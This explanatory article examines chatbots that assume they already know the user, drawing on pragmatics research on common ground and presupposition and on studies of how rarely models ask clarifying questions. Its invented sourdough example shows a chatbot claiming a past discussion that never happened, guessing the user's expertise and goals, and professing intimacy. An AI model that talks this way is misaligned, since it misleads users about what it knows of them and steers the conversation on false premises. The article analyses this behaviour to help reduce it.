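# Chatbots that assume they already know the user, and the system prompts meant to prevent it

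## What it means for a chatbot to assume acquaintance

A chatbot shows assumed familiarity when it writes or acts as if it knows something about the user that nothing available to it supports. It may refer to a conversation that never happened, treat a beginner as an expert, or carry on as if the user had already agreed to a goal. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting how a given text continues. Developers can try to prevent assumed familiarity with a first-meeting instruction, a line that tells the model to treat the user as someone it has not met and whose views it does not know.

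Take an invented case. A person opens a chatbot for the first time and types, "How long does a sourdough starter keep in the fridge?" (A starter is the live culture that makes the bread rise.) The reply, with its assumptions numbered, is this:

> It will keep for months if you feed it once a week. As we discussed, rye flour suits it better than white (1). You already know what hydration does to acidity, so I'll skip that (2). Since you're really working towards selling your bread, aim for consistency (3). I'll stop there, because you like short answers (4). I can tell how much this starter means to you (5). Now, back to the rescue plan we're here to finish (6).

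The first sentence would suit almost anyone who asked. The rest depends on facts about this person: an earlier discussion, some knowledge of baking chemistry, a plan to sell bread, a taste for short answers, an emotional attachment, and an unfinished job that brought them here. The person mentioned none of these. Writing "your starter" would also have been an assumption, but a fair one, because somebody who asks how long a starter keeps very likely has one or is about to get one.

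### What the model can read

What the model could have known depends on its context, meaning all the text it can read when it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of documentation for developers, likens the context to a working memory and separates it from the far larger body of text that went into training. When the sourdough question arrives, the context holds at most the following:

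- The system prompt: instructions from the company or developer, which come before the user's first message and which the user usually cannot see. The developer normally wrote them before this person turned up, so they describe users in general.
- Definitions of any tools the model may call, such as a web search, and any files the developer has attached.
- Inserted memories, if the product has a memory feature, which is software that stores facts or past chats and inserts them into the context of later sessions. A first-time user has none.
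- One message of ten words.

A session is one conversation, from first message to last. The model carries nothing from one session to the next unless software supplies it, and by default it carries nothing from one turn to the next either. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface developers use to reach the Claude models as "stateless", meaning that the developer's program resends the whole conversation with every new message. An optional feature, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation between requests, but it expires five minutes after the last one.

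Developers may also write the assistant's earlier turns themselves. If someone pasted in a made-up exchange about rye flour, "as we discussed" would have support because the model could read the exchange in its context, even though the discussion never happened.

A chatbot that has only ten words from a user may still write "as we discussed", and part of the reason may lie in training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Developers then give it text laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", have it write the Assistant's turns, and adjust it until those turns come out as they want. In the preference training stage, the model learns to produce replies that human or automatic raters prefer. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes a version in which people rank two or more texts and training pushes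 the model towards texts like the higher-ranked ones.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model trained this way still works rather like an author writing a character, and that it builds the character partly out of the people in its training text. One of the paper's examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to a question about why humans crave sugar, which referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". If the paper is right, "as we discussed" could have a similar origin, since the training text must include many messages between people who really had discussed something. This is a guess, because the sugar answer is only evidence that a model can talk as if it were human, which is different from talking as if it knew the reader.

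### Common ground and presupposition

People in conversation rely on common ground, the information each assumes they both know and accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example of two people who have the same information without it being common ground. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about the visit, but neither knows that the other knows. If Betty had emailed them together, the visit would have been common ground between them.

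In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Herbert Clark divides common ground into two types. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, so two paediatricians who have just met can each assume the other knows a good deal of medicine. Personal common ground comes from things that particular people have done or talked about together. Strangers start with only the communal type. Clark thinks chatbots can establish little of the personal type because they have no biographical memories. A memory feature offers a weak substitute, a record of some past chats, and only for users who have chatted before.

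Clark also sets out a condition, due to the philosopher David Lewis, that is useful for chatbots. A proposition is common ground for two people if there is some basis for it, such as an event or an agreement, that meets three requirements:

1. Both have information that the basis holds.
2. The basis indicates to each of them that they both have this information.
3. The basis indicates to each of them that the proposition is true.

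"As we discussed" would need an earlier discussion as its basis. There was none, so the claim fails the first requirement. Memory features can cause a subtler failure. Suppose the user mentioned rye flour three months ago and software has now inserted that fact into the context. The model can read it, and the user may well remember saying it but may not know that the chatbot still has it. That fails the second requirement and puts the two in the same position as Fred and Barney.

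A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many words and constructions that carry one, including verbs like "stop" and "continue" and phrases like "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago". The usual test is whether it survives when the sentence becomes a question or a denial. "Is the rescue plan finished?" and "The rescue plan isn't finished" both presuppose that there is a rescue plan. A user who answers the question with "no" leaves that assumption unchallenged, and to reject it they have to object to the question itself.

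Listeners often accept what a speaker takes for granted and adjust their picture of the situation to fit, which philosophers call accommodation. When a stranger says "my sister is waiting outside", accommodation is harmless, because the stranger knows whether she has a sister. A chatbot that assumes familiarity instead takes for granted facts about the listener, who is the one person in a position to know them. The listener then has to notice and correct the mistake.

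### The forms it takes

Christopher Horrocks, a technologist at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI independently of the university, sorted the behaviour into five categories in the Sampo Diagnostic Kit's *Assumed Familiarity* (2026), a set of prompts for auditing transcripts that Horrocks has tried on six systems. Horrocks states in *About* that the kit is not a benchmark and does not rank systems. The categories are one person's working list, but they are usable because each comes with an exclusion, a similar-looking behaviour that an auditor should not count.

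Fabricated continuity, also called invented shared history, is a reference to shared history, agreements or established preferences that do not exist. The phrase "as we discussed" in the sourdough reply is its plainest form. An accurate summary of something from earlier in the transcript is recall and does not count.

In inferred expertise, the model assumes the user has a certain level of skill and answers at that level, skipping explanations or using jargon, as when the reply leaves out hydration. The category also includes broad labels that overgeneralize from a narrow fact. In Horrocks's example, a user mentions having "no website experience" and is told "you're not super technical". If the user's own wording shows expertise, for instance by using technical terms correctly, a technical answer just responds to what the user wrote.

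Projected intent means attributing goals or motives to the user that they have not expressed, as in "What you're really trying to do here is…". The definition excludes cases where a request is truly ambiguous and the model asks the user to confirm its guess, as in "I'm interpreting this as X — is that right?"

Presumed preference means making a choice for the user based on a preference they never stated, as in "I'll use Python since that's your language". A default does not count if the model presents it as a starting point and invites the user to change it. Horrocks also includes silent choices, where the model picks a format or skips an option because of who it takes the user to be. These are hard to audit because every reply must have some length and use some units, and a transcript seldom shows why the model chose them, so an auditor who counts silent presumptions is partly guessing.

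Unearned intimacy is language that implies a closer relationship than the conversation has established, such as "We both know how this usually goes" or "I can tell this one's important to you". Casual tone doesn't count, because a phrase like "Hey, no worries!" doesn't imply that the chatbot knows anything about the user.

The categories overlap. Horrocks gives "Since you prefer X" as an example of fabricated continuity and "since you prefer concise answers" as an example of presumed preference. The rule is to file each such line under the category that fits it best, but two careful auditors could still disagree. The total count of assumptions is therefore probably more reliable than the split between categories.

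A chatbot can also presume to know why the conversation is taking place. Horrocks's scheme would mostly class this as projected intent, but it deserves its own category. "Back to the rescue plan we're here to finish" attributes a goal to the user, but it also treats the session as having an agreed purpose. A wrong guess about that purpose can shape everything that follows, including which questions the model skips as unnecessary, whereas a wrong guess about one goal may spoil only one suggestion. This category excludes cases where the context supplies the purpose. If a shop's system prompt establishes that visitors come to return goods, the model can reasonably open with returns, as long as it notices when a visitor wants something else.

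### The support test

A chatbot assumes familiarity when it treats something about the user as settled without any support from the context. If it leaves the assumption open to correction, for example by asking "Are you baking to sell, or for yourself?", it is finding out in an ordinary way. The opposite fault is over-correction, in which the chatbot ignores what the user did say or asks needless questions, such as whether someone who has just said they bake for a living has baked before.

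Horrocks explicitly counts a correct guess about something the user never offered as a presumption. Such a guess is sometimes harmless and may save the user time. But the user cannot tell from the wording whether the chatbot knew or guessed, and the same habit will produce wrong guesses about other users.

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models on a question closely related to the first. Each model received three facts about a fictional user and tasks such as writing a dating profile, choosing a $100 birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A judge model (a language model that scores the replies of another) sorted every claim about the user into one of four classes. Grounded claims restated the facts, and reasonable claims went one common-sense step further. Stereotype claims guessed details from the user's occupation or group, and fabricated claims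 had no basis. As with Horrocks, matching the fictional user's full profile did not count in a claim's favour if the three facts did not support it. Stereotype and fabricated claims together made up 35% to 49% of each model's claims. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim went too far.

Those percentages don't measure how often chatbots presume things in ordinary conversation. Asking for a description of an apartment the model knows nothing about invites invention, and that task produced the highest rate, 59%, compared with 27% for the gift task. The four classes also record only how well a claim is supported, so they don't show how often the models presented their guesses as guesses. Still, the study shows that people can apply the first half of the test consistently, and that models given a few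 facts and a reason to personalise will readily go beyond those facts.

The test also separates assumed familiarity from three things that can look like it. A friendly tone passes because it assumes nothing about the user. So does a reasonable default, such as giving quantities in grams and offering to convert them. Accurate recall passes when the earlier remark is in the context and bears on the present question, and the second condition is easy to miss. Carrigan (2026) describes asking GPT-5.2 about a book and getting comments that made no sense, because the model was talking about a different book project from a conversation a month before. Carrigan had told the model about that project, but nothing supported its assumption that the new question was about the same book.

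## How strangers talk on first meeting, and how a chat with a model differs

Strangers have no shared past to draw on, but they can usually start a conversation without inventing one. They start with guesses about each other's background, ask about what they can't guess, and drop any guess that turns out wrong. A chatbot talking to a new user has more general knowledge than any human stranger but far fewer clues about who the user is.

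### What strangers can take for granted

Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, imagines meeting a woman called Ann at a party and learning that she speaks English, comes from New Zealand and works as an ophthalmologist. Because Clark also speaks English, he can assume that Ann knows much the same vocabulary and grammar as he does. He can also assume that she knows a lot about New Zealand's history and geography and about the anatomy and diseases of the eye, but he does not know most of the details himself. Clark calls these details inside information, which members of a community expect one another to have. Outsiders have only outside information, a rough idea of the kinds of thing that insiders know. If Ann and Clark then discover that they both love classical music, they can immediately assume that they share a large stock of inside information and start discussing *Aida*.

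Communal common ground works this way only once two people have established which communities they belong to. Clark's principle of justification is that people treat something as common ground only when they believe they have a proper shared basis for it. Some bases are better than others. Two people looking at a conch shell on a beach have excellent evidence that they both know the shell is there, but poor evidence that they both know it is six years old.

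Knowing what a community's members know usually goes with belonging to it, but a language model can produce the inside information of ophthalmologists, New Zealanders and opera lovers without being any of them. At the start of a session, it lacks evidence about which of these communities the user belongs to. A doctor normally finds out that a stranger is also a doctor before discussing corneal disease with them in technical terms. A model can write the same technical answer for anyone, so its ability to do so is no evidence about the reader. Inferred expertise, one of the categories in Horrocks's scheme, amounts to claiming communal common ground without checking that the user is a member.

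Personal common ground is harder to establish, because only joint experience supplies it. A correct guess is not enough. In another of Clark's examples, he and his son both believe that he will be home at six. Each believes it because of a note he left for the other, but neither read the other's note, so neither has good grounds for treating the plan as shared. Similarly, a chatbot that happens to guess a user's plans correctly lacks good grounds for treating them as shared.

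### How strangers find out the rest

*Topical talk, ritual and the social organization of relationships* (Maynard and Zimmerman, 1984) describes an experiment in which researchers told pairs of strangers and pairs of acquaintances either to "get to know" one another or to "warm up" before a debate. Both kinds of pair talked about the setting, which is a safe subject because both people are in it. Some participants, presumably the acquainted ones, opened a topic with an announcement that relied on what the two already knew about each other. Strangers used what Maynard and Zimmerman call pre-topical sequences, short exchanges in which they learned what categories the other person belonged to and what that person did. A typical one might open with "Are you a student here?" These exchanges let the pair negotiate who would talk and about what. Maynard and Zimmerman also consider them a kind of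 ritual, the proper way into talk about one's own life.

Svennevig (2014), in *Direct and indirect self-presentation in first conversations*, describes a standard three-part sequence in which one person asks the other to say something about themselves, the other answers, and the first responds to the answer. According to Svennevig, the sequence helps to build a relationship by showing attention to the other person, claiming common ground and establishing cooperation. If someone says they come from Bergen and the listener replies "my sister lives there", the listener claims a connection based on what the other person has just said. A chatbot that says "Since you're really working towards selling your bread" claims this kind of connection with no question or answer before it.

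Svennevig also found that strangers sometimes give background information without being asked directly, when the topic calls for it. This is probably closer to how chatbot users reveal facts about themselves. Someone asking about gluten-free flour may mention a daughter with coeliac disease, and the model then has reason to assume that the bread must be safe for her. Svennevig's earlier book, *Getting Acquainted in Conversation*, treats presenting oneself, introducing topics and building shared context as separate tasks in a first conversation, and a chatbot user may well need only the last two.

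Claims about shared knowledge also affect the relationship between speakers. Enfield argues in *Common ground as a resource for social affiliation* that how people manage information in conversation always has social consequences. On that view, a speaker who says "as we discussed" when no discussion took place gets a fact wrong and also treats the listener as someone they know.

### How a false assumption enters the conversation

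*Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (David Lewis, 1979) gives a rule for accommodation, the way listeners go along with what a speaker takes for granted. If someone says something that requires a presupposition that hasn't yet been established, that presupposition comes into existence at once, other things being equal and within certain limits, provided nobody objects. This is why it sounds odd to say "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children." The first half has already established that Fred has children, so the second half adds nothing.

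In conversation, what the parties take for granted tends to shift so that whatever someone has just said becomes acceptable. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where four bad pitches, called balls, entitle the batter to walk to first base. If a batter walks after three, the umpire does not add a fourth ball to make the walk legal.

The sourdough reply from the previous section shows how this could happen. The user had asked only how long a starter keeps, but the chatbot wrote, "Since you're really working towards selling your bread, aim for consistency." With the "since" clause, the chatbot gave a plan to sell bread as the reason for its advice, as if the user had already accepted it.

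Suppose the user finds the advice interesting and types, "How do I make it more consistent?" The user has not mentioned selling but has not objected to the idea, so by Lewis's rule the plan to sell now counts as shared background. The next reply recommends a logbook for each batch, a standard loaf weight and a costing sheet, which is advice for running a small bakery, although the user wanted a decent loaf for Saturday. The user can still write "I'm not selling anything", but the longer they wait, the more of the advice they will have to discard.

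Accommodation changes what is taken for granted in a conversation, but not the facts. Lewis allows that people may go along with a presupposition just for the sake of argument. A chatbot user may also let one pass because they missed it or decided it wasn't worth correcting. These cases look the same in the transcript, so by Clark's standard the user's silence is a poor basis for common ground.

The software makes the error more persistent because the sentence about selling bread stays in the context alongside the user's own words, and the model rereads it at every turn. The transcript is evidence that the chatbot mentioned selling, but not that the user plans to sell. A model that treats its own earlier guess as information about the user has confused the two.

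A related problem occurs in dialogue tasks where each partner can see only part of the scene. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how people and language systems use context, notes that such partners can believe they have agreed when they disagree. The view in a chat is similarly divided, because the user usually cannot see the system prompt and the model cannot see the user's surroundings.

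### Where a chat with a model differs

Strangers don't always talk to get acquainted. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, point out that people establish understanding differently depending on their purpose and medium, and that casual gossip works differently from a call to directory assistance. Someone calling for a telephone number doesn't introduce themselves or ask about the operator's background. A typical chatbot user is more like this caller than a party guest, because they arrive with a task. It is therefore normal for users not to introduce themselves, and a chatbot doesn't need to ask for an introduction or fill in the missing details itself.

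Strangers also learn a lot about each other before anyone asks a question. Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, mention age, dress and dialect as cues from which people infer common ground. They cite an experiment in which students estimated very accurately what proportion of other students would know certain landmarks. A typed message carries few of these cues. Fried and colleagues wrote in 2022 that language models had little or no direct access to most kinds of context that people rely on, including the physical setting. Many chatbots now accept pictures and speech, which helps when a user supplies them, but a chatbot can still learn very little about a user from a first message of ten typed words. The user and the chatbot also have no shared room to talk about, as Maynard and Zimmerman's pairs did.

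Another difference is that the acquaintance can be one-sided. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year knows its manner and strengths, and may reasonably feel that they know it. But if the product has no memory feature, the model starts every session with no information from earlier ones. A regular customer at a ticket office can see when the clerk is new, but a chatbot keeps the same name and much the same style, so the user has no such signal and may refer to an earlier conversation that the model cannot read. Treating the user as a stranger then fits the information the model has, though it may not match how the user sees the relationship.

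### Does a conversation need a shared reason?

The sixth assumption in the sourdough reply was that the chatbot and the user were there to finish a rescue plan. According to Skantze and Doğruöz, this sort of assumption matters so much because the reason for a conversation is part of common ground. Two people chatting at a bus stop both know that they are making small talk, so they know which subjects are suitable and what a remark is likely to imply.

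Developers present "open-domain" chatbots as able to talk about anything, and they have tried to make tests of these systems as open as possible by giving people almost no instructions. Skantze and Doğruöz argue that this has the opposite effect, which they call the open-domain paradox. Human conversation is varied because people talk in so many specific situations, and when researchers remove the situation, very little variety is left.

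The evidence comes mainly from an earlier study by the same two researchers. They labelled a sample of published chats with Meena, a Google chatbot, using an existing list of 39 kinds of talk, including gossip, joking around, making plans and breaking bad news. The list was based on diaries that 48 university students had kept for a week. Almost all of the chats were small talk. Chats between Google employees whom the Meena team had paired at random and asked to talk about anything were also almost all small talk, so knowing that their partner was a machine was probably not the main reason people kept to it.

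The researchers also had a person try other kinds of talk with Blender, a chatbot from Meta, such as making a joint decision. The tester could start with, "We have 1000 dollars. Let's decide how we spend it together." Blender did much worse than a human partner at these tasks, although an evaluation without set tasks had rated it about as good as people.

These results are good evidence that an empty setting produces small talk and that success at small talk is little indication of other abilities. They are weaker evidence that every conversation needs a shared reason. The tester in the Blender experiment chose the kind of talk in advance, so the variety there was part of the design, and nobody tested whether giving the Google employees a purpose would make their conversations more varied. Skantze and Doğruöz also say that small talk has a reason too, such as passing the time or avoiding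 rudeness. If that counts, it is hard to think of any conversation without a reason, and the claim that every conversation needs one risks being true by definition.

Later developments count against the paper's practical advice. Skantze and Doğruöz doubted that one system could serve across many contexts and thought it might be more fruitful to build a large variety of specialised ones. Since then, general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have become the familiar kind of chatbot, and people use the same assistant for recipes, computer code and legal worries. Most people open a chatbot because they want something, and a first message such as "How long does a sourdough starter keep in the fridge?" is enough to establish that the conversation will be question and answer. The paper's argument therefore holds in a weaker form. A conversation does need some purpose, but one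 party can supply it in a single line, with no prior agreement.

The user's first message often leaves out the reason for the request. Skantze and Doğruöz compare the ChatGPT of 2023, which in their view did not adjust its answers to the user's knowledge or needs, with a librarian who asks a student "Is it for a homework?" and "Which grade are you at?" These questions help the librarian give a suitable answer and let the student state the purpose. A chatbot that guesses correctly may give an equally suitable answer, but it has still decided for the user why they came. Often the chatbot needs neither to ask nor to guess, because the answer is the same for everyone. For example, a professional and a beginner can store a sourdough starter the same way. Asking about the user's purpose before every answer would be an overcorrection, but experiments that count models' clarifying questions suggest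 that models are far from doing this.

### What people presuppose about a chatbot

Users also make assumptions about chatbots. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) had 32 Hungarian university students chat in English with Meta's BlenderBot on three consecutive days, producing 96 conversations and 3,508 utterances. The students were 22 years old on average and had at least upper-intermediate English. On the first day, the researchers told them to introduce themselves, try to get to know the chatbot and talk about anything they liked. On the other two days, the students continued chatting. The researchers counted openings and endings, then read the conversations turn by turn for signs of what the students assumed.

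| Dombi and colleagues: 32 conversations a day | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per conversation | 344 | 439 | 439 |
| Average turns per conversation | 30 | 37 | 39 |
| Opened with a greeting and nothing else | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Ended with no goodbye | 25 | 22 | 21 |

The conversations grew longer after the first day and then levelled off. Dombi and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had worked out how to talk to the bot. Plain greetings became less common, partly because some students opened by mentioning the previous days.

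Most obviously, the students assumed the bot had general knowledge, and this often worked. One had an ordinary exchange with it about *Game of Thrones*. But when another wrote "May the force be with you", the bot missed the *Star Wars* reference and assured them that everything would work out. Many students also relied on social routines such as "how are you?", which the bot handled well. When one said they were feeling a bit down, it offered sympathy and accepted their wish to talk about something else.

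Indirect meaning caused much more trouble. A student who thought the bot was losing concentration asked, "Cat got your tongue?" The bot agreed and said it was angry with its cat. The student took this for a joke, but the bot kept complaining about the cat and the student left. Another student made ironic remarks about the bot's many pets, and when these had no effect, asked it directly to change the subject. Dombi and colleagues found that conversations went better when people had modest expectations in this respect or were ready to revise them.

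Students also expected the bot to stay consistent with what it had already said. One student tried to build on its earlier statement that it disliked snakes, but the bot replied that it loved them and kept several as pets. A few turns later it said it disliked them again, and the student ended the chat. Expecting consistency was reasonable by Clark's standard, since both sides had the earlier statement in the same conversation.

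In the transcripts, the bot also makes a few assumptions about the students, though the study did not set out to count them. When one student said that most of their classes had been cancelled, the bot said it was sorry to hear it. The student corrected it, replying, "Don't be sorry, it's great, finally I can rest." In another conversation, a student said they were studying English linguistics, and two turns later the bot remarked that nurses were badly underpaid. It may have mistaken the student for a nurse or changed the subject. The student typed the command to end the session without asking what it meant.

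Dombi and colleagues describe several students who left in this way when the bot contradicted itself or lost track of the conversation, without telling it what was wrong. Lewis's rule depends on listeners objecting to what they don't accept, but these students gave the bot nothing it could use to correct itself. The study cannot show how common this is. Of the 96 conversations, 68 ended with no goodbye, but the researchers did not report how many of those followed a breakdown, and some students may have stopped because they had talked for long enough.

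Other features of the study limit how far its findings apply to present-day assistants. BlenderBot was an older system that talked as if it had a human life, and it told at least two students on the first day that it had just been walking its dog. The students were also told to get to know it, which encouraged social talk that a person with a sourdough question would probably skip. The researchers did not interview the students, so their findings about presuppositions rest on their own reading of the text. They suggest that later studies show participants their conversations and ask what they were thinking at the time.

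## Experiments comparing models with people in the same dialogue

The BlenderBot transcripts show a chatbot misjudging its partners, but they don't show how a person would have replied in its place. Researchers can make that comparison by taking a conversation between two people, stopping it just before one of them speaks, and having a model write the next message, which they then compare with the person's real one.

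In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared a model with people in 100 English conversations from each of three existing collections. In one, crowd workers with some training gave other people emotional support. In another, teachers gave one-to-one English lessons in a chatroom. In the third, one crowd worker tried to persuade another to donate to charity. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, played the supporter, teacher or persuader. Wherever that person had written a message, the model wrote its own, given the conversation up to that point and a brief instruction such as "Roleplay a therapist". Its replies were not added to the conversation, so the history it received contained only what the two people had written.

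The researchers counted three kinds of grounding acts, which are turns that build or check common ground. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, and a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. An acknowledgement is a message such as "I see". To tell the two kinds of question apart, they suggest putting "O.K." before the question, which sounds natural with a follow-up but awkward with a clarifying question.

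In one lesson, a student described being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor". To clarify, the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 didn't ask what the role was and replied that this was great to hear and that leading a class was a big responsibility.

### How often models ask, and where

The simplest measure is the base rate, the percentage of messages that contain a given act. A model could match the human base rate and still ask at the wrong moments, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

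kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each ask a question on three of a conversation's ten turns, a base rate of 30%, but only one of those turns is the same for both. They agree on six turns, one where both ask and five where neither does, so observed agreement is 0.6. Asking at random at the same rate would produce agreement of 0.58 (0.3 × 0.3 for both asking, plus 0.7 × 0.7 for neither). Kappa is therefore (0.6 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.05. It would be 1 if they had asked on the same three turns, and −0.43 if they had never asked on the same turn.

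| Shaikh and colleagues: share of messages | People | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: follow-up questions | 27.9% | 10.8% | 0.12 |
| Emotional support: acknowledgements | 12.9% | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| Emotional support: clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Teaching: follow-up questions | 12.0% | 11.6% | 0.17 |
| Teaching: acknowledgements | 16.6% | 5.7% | 0.18 |
| Teaching: clarifying questions | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.00 |
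| Persuasion: follow-up questions | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.03 |
| Persuasion: acknowledgements | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.26 |
| Persuasion: clarifying questions | 0.3% | 0% | 0.00 |

In the paper's main result, the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. The nine rows above average closer to 73%, but the variation between them matters more than the average. As a teacher, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the human teachers did. It almost never asked clarifying questions in any role, but the human persuaders asked only about three per thousand messages, so the gap in persuasion was small.

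The acknowledgement gap partly reflects the length of the replies. An acknowledgement counted only when it made up the whole message, so "I understand" followed by a paragraph of advice did not count.

Two people won't always ask a question at the same moment, so the models' kappa values should be compared with the agreement between people. The researchers showed therapists and counsellors 50 of the emotional-support conversations, cut off midway, and had two of them write the next message for each. Kappa between the two was about 0.36 for follow-up questions, 0.30 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifying questions, though the last figure is based on very few cases. A realistic target for a model is therefore around 0.4, and GPT-3.5 was well below that.

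None of this measures assumed familiarity directly. Shaikh and colleagues describe the model's replies as presuming common ground, but they counted missing questions and acknowledgements, not explicit claims to know the user. A reply to the sourdough question that said only "several months, if you feed it weekly" would contain no grounding act, although it assumes nothing about the user. A reply that began "As we discussed" would also contain none, although it presupposes an earlier discussion. "How is the plan to sell your bread going?" would count as a follow-up question even though it presupposes a plan that nobody mentioned, so a model could score better on this test while assuming more.

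### The case against preference training

The researchers also tested other OpenAI models on the emotional-support conversations. GPT-3.5 Instruct, which OpenAI had trained with an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29% of its messages, close to the 28% for people. GPT-4 did so in 12%. Something in the newer training seemed to discourage questions, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about it to show what.

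The researchers trained their own model, starting from Mistral 7B, a small open model. They first used supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate example dialogues, and ran the emotional-support test on ten versions saved during training. Agreement with people showed no measurable trend. They then gave the best of these versions preference training on UltraFeedback, a dataset that pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one, and again saved ten versions. This time agreement fell as training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

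Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the ten snapshots come from one training run and are not independent experiments. After preference training, the Mistral model asked fewer follow-up questions (16% of messages, down from 20%), but it used acknowledgments more often and asked slightly more clarifying questions. For all three acts, the places where the model used them matched the places where people did less closely than before.

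The finding is also supported by results from versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had already trained on human preferences, using two methods. Agreement fell by 39% with one method and 42.5% with the other, and base rates fell by 7% and 12%.

UltraFeedback itself contains a likely reason. The researchers found questions in 13.77% of its preferred replies and 18.35% of its rejected ones. Their search was crude, since it would also count rhetorical questions and closing offers like "Would you like more detail?", but training on these pairs slightly but steadily discourages a model from asking questions.

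Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, repeat an explanation from earlier work for why raters mark questions down. Raters who label a single reply can see what an answer provides now, but not the better answer that a question would have led to. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) tested a fix, which is to collect preferences over two turns instead of one. On question-answering tasks, models trained this way did better than models trained on single-reply labels, and they could learn to judge when a question was worth asking.

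Raters may miss assumed familiarity for the same reason, though none of these studies tested this. A rater who didn't write the prompt can't tell whether "since you're selling your bread" is true of the person who did, so if the advice reads well, the false assumption may not lower the reply's rating.

### Telling the model to ask

Shaikh and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a system prompt that told GPT-3.5 to "ask clarification questions to verify that you understand what a person is saying", ask follow-up questions, and acknowledge what the person said.

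Follow-up questions rose from 10.76% to 42.32% of the model's messages. This was an over-correction, at about one and a half times the human supporters' rate of 27.87%. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.16%, still less than half the human rate. The model and the supporters still agreed poorly on where to ask questions. For clarifying questions, kappa was slightly below zero, so the model's placement matched the supporters' no better than chance.

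The researchers concluded that prompting alone was unlikely to close the gap. For follow-up questions that seems slightly too pessimistic, because kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.26 and the therapists reached only 0.36 with each other. The experiment also tested only one prompt, on one model that is now several generations old. Still, it is easier to change how often a model asks questions than how well it times them. A first-meeting instruction requires a different change, since a model can stop assuming things about the user without asking more questions.

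### Real chat logs

Single turns cut from human conversations are weak evidence of what happens when people bring their own problems to a chatbot. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses logs of 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compares them with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns. Its labels agreed reasonably well with human labels overall, but the check included only seven clarifications.

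The best-known results are that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. Both figures compare assistants with users in the same chats, but assistants and users have different roles. For example, "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up request, and an assistant rarely has reason to say it. MultiWOZ offers a fairer comparison because people play the assistant, although its tasks differ from those in the logs. Those people clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the chatbots. The follow-up result is better supported, because human users in MultiWOZ made only 1.7 times as many follow-up requests as human assistants, far less than the sixteenfold gap between users and chatbots.

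The clearest difference was in how often users corrected the assistant, which they did in 18% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with human assistants. A typical correction was "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python". In WildChat, a user's first reaction was a correction or a restatement of the request 12% of the time, and after one such turn the chance of another was 30%. The increase could come from a wrong assumption that stays in the context or from a request that was hard or vague from the start, but the logs aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

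The chatbots also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. The extra material is tiresome to read, but it isn't always presumptuous. A long answer that covers three possible situations assumes less about the user than a short one that covers only one without saying so.

The researchers built Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a small model to predict, from the opening request alone, whether the user would go on to ask for more, correct the assistant, clarify something or do none of these. They kept the requests where the prediction was confident and correct. A model being tested should ask a follow-up question if the user went on to ask for more, ask a clarifying question if the user went on to correct the assistant or clarify something, and otherwise answer the request.

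Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23.23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and about 2% of those that did. All seven came close to never asking a question. A program that never asked one would score 24%, because 139 of the 578 requests in the test set needed none.

The scoring is strict, however. The benchmark requires a clarifying question for "I need to remove a heart", which almost anyone would ask about, but also for "What causes tailbone pain?", where a list of common causes would serve most people well enough. A low score therefore reflects sensible general answers as well as real presumption.

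Shaikh and colleagues then used a forecaster to decide, for each request, whether to add an instruction to ask. This raised the small model Llama 3.1 8B to 54.48%. Part of the gain is an artifact of the test, because forecasters of the same design had chosen the test requests. But the result suggests that a prompt works better when something other than the model decides when to ask, a decision the blanket instruction of 2023 left to the model.

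### Whether the gap persists in newer models

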